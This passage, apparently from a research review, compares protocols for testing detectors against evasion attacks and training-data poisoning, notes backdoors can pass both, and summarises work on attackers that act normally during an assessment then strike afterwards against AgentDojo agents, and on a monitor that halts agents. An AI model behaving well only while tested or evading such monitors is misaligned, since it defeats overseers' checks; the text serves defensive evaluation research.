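Two existing protocols cover parts of this design. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source tool with more than 50 attacks, over ten of them for poisoning. The tool first runs two quick checks, one for misleading gradients and one that estimates robustness from how well a network separates its classes. It then runs attacks under several norms and reports the average and the worst result.

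The experiments cover ten CIFAR-10 image classifiers and include no poisoning. On average, robust accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower than under L∞ alone, and the average over norms was 12.3 points lower. The gap between average and worst was therefore 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5. The worst norm is the one with the lowest robust accuracy for the whole model. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack could only lower that accuracy or leave it unchanged.

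Talluri also proposes a single security score:

0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success) + 0.2 × the share of inputs with proven robustness.

Like other averages, this score can hide an attack that always works. A detector with 95% accuracy and no proven robustness scores 0.78 if none of five attacks works, and its score falls only to 0.70 if one always works and the other four never do.

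The quick robustness estimate ranked the ten models much as AutoAttack did, so it could help a tester discard weak designs early. It would be a poor check for targeted poison, because it averages distances over whole classes and one misplaced program would barely change the average.

*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) covers the poisoning half. The thesis proposes a "3D evaluation matrix" whose dimensions are poisoning attacks, data sanitisation and adversarial training. It uses the matrix to test SecureLearn, the defence mentioned earlier, which corrects or removes suspicious training samples and then trains on slightly altered ones. The tests cover random label flips, mislabelled clusters of samples and mislabelled outliers, at rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. They use four learning algorithms and three data sets, one of flower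 measurements and two of handwritten digits.

In the matrix, Paracha tests sanitisation and adversarial training separately as well as together, which helps to show which part of a defence is working. An operator could add this comparison to the full protocol by repeating a few runs with the data filter off.

All the attacks in the matrix take place during training. The defence includes adversarial training, but Paracha judges it by the false discovery rate after poisoning and does not alter any test inputs. The attackers have limited knowledge throughout, as the thesis acknowledges, and the lowest poisoning rate in its main tables is far above what a targeted attack needs.

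The detailed results are less favourable than the summary figures quoted earlier (recall above 75% and a false discovery rate of 6%). For naive Bayes on MNIST digits, recall was only about 57% and the false discovery rate stayed near 29%. The comparison with other defences also needs checking, because one rival's recall figures on the flower data match or nearly match its figures on MNIST for all four algorithms, which looks like a copying error.

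| | Auto-ART's experiments | Paracha's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Altered test inputs | Yes, under several norms | No |
| Poisoned training data | No | Yes, three attacks |
| Both together | No | No |
| FPR and FNR | Neither, only robust accuracy | FNR from recall, but no FPR |
| Worst case | Worst norm for each model | Separate result for each attack |

Using both protocols wouldn't test evasion and poisoning together. A detector could pass Auto-ART after clean training and pass Paracha's matrix on unaltered inputs but still contain a backdoor.

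### An attacker who waits until the test is over

A more basic objection is that no finite test can show how a system will behave afterwards. Singh (2026) proves a version of this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Suppose an attacker does nothing unusual during an assessment, can tell when it has ended, and still has access to the system. If nobody can withdraw the pass and nobody checks later behaviour, a better statistical test doesn't solve the problem. Any test that reliably passes unattacked systems will also pass this one, because they look the same during the test. The expected harm then grows in proportion to how long the system runs unchecked.

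Singh tried this on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. All 48 assessments ended in a pass. In the tasks that followed, a simulated attacker caused security violations in 96 of 192 cases, while the 191 matched runs without interference had none.

The protocol's confidence intervals still describe the detector, the attacks and the kinds of input in the test, but a company misuses them if it treats them as a guarantee for next year. If the detector retrains every month, the result is out of date even sooner, because the next batch of data may contain new poison. The company should at least run each new version on the trusted test set, which requires no new attacks.

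Monitoring after deployment can limit the harm. Singh tested a monitor that permanently stops an agent when violations become too frequent to fit an agreed normal rate. Against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the monitor's current value, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment of 24 tasks. Part of this drop came from the agents completing fewer tasks, only 12.21 on average. The violation rate per task run fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 6%.

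A monitor like this needs trustworthy information about what went wrong, which is harder to get for a detector. An operator can estimate how many alarms are false by checking a random sample of them, but misses are much rarer among the inputs that get through. The scanner in section one lets through about 989,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, so a random check of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of finding any. The operator could instead regularly run known malware through the live detector. That would reveal a general rise in the FNR after retraining, but not a new evasion attack or a wrong verdict on one particular file.

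### What the full test costs, and a smaller one

For image classifiers, the attacks may take less computing time than the training. Talluri measured full AutoAttack at 1,080 seconds for a small network and 5,420 seconds for a very large one, on one high-end graphics processor. At those speeds, 270 runs would take between 81 hours and 17 days. Talluri elsewhere gives about 360 seconds per model, so these figures are rough. Training a classifier to resist attacks under several norms would take an estimated 48 to 72 processor-hours on CIFAR-10. Training 45 of them would take one processor 90 to 135 days, which is too long for many university groups.

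Many malware detectors train much faster, but altering files can be slow. On one processor, producing the 540,000 altered files in the example would take about six days at one second per file, or just over a year at one minute per file. A company could divide the work among many machines.

Human work is harder to divide up. If a person needs one minute to confirm the origin of each benign sample, checking 96,000 samples takes 1,600 hours, most of a working year, while checking 3,000 takes 50 hours. An adaptive attack also needs an expert, because the automated attackers tested so far miss many weaknesses that experts find.

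The objection about resources is therefore fair for the full design, but a small group can still test evasion and poisoning on the same models with a reduced version. This version would keep both directions of poisoning, at one low rate chosen for the most likely threat, and use three seeds. It would run a standard, a withheld and an adaptive evasion attack. If the poison has a trigger, the adaptive attack would include it.

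| | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rates besides zero | 4 | 1 |
| Seeds per setting | 5 | 3 |
| Trained models | 45 | 9 |
| Attack families | 6 | 3 |
| Attack runs | 270 | 27 |
| Trusted benign samples | 96,000 | 3,000 |
| Margin for a change in the FNR, if seeds vary by 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Proven success rate if an attack on a target works with every seed | above 55% | above 37% |

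The reduced version tests only one poisoning rate, so it can't show how much poison a detector tolerates before its error rates rise. It can't measure an FPR near 0.1% with any precision, and it can support a claim that the rate is below 0.1% only if the detector raises no false alarms. An attack that fails on a target with all three seeds might still work in up to 63% of training runs. The reduced version can therefore show that a detector is vulnerable, but it provides much weaker evidence that one is safe.
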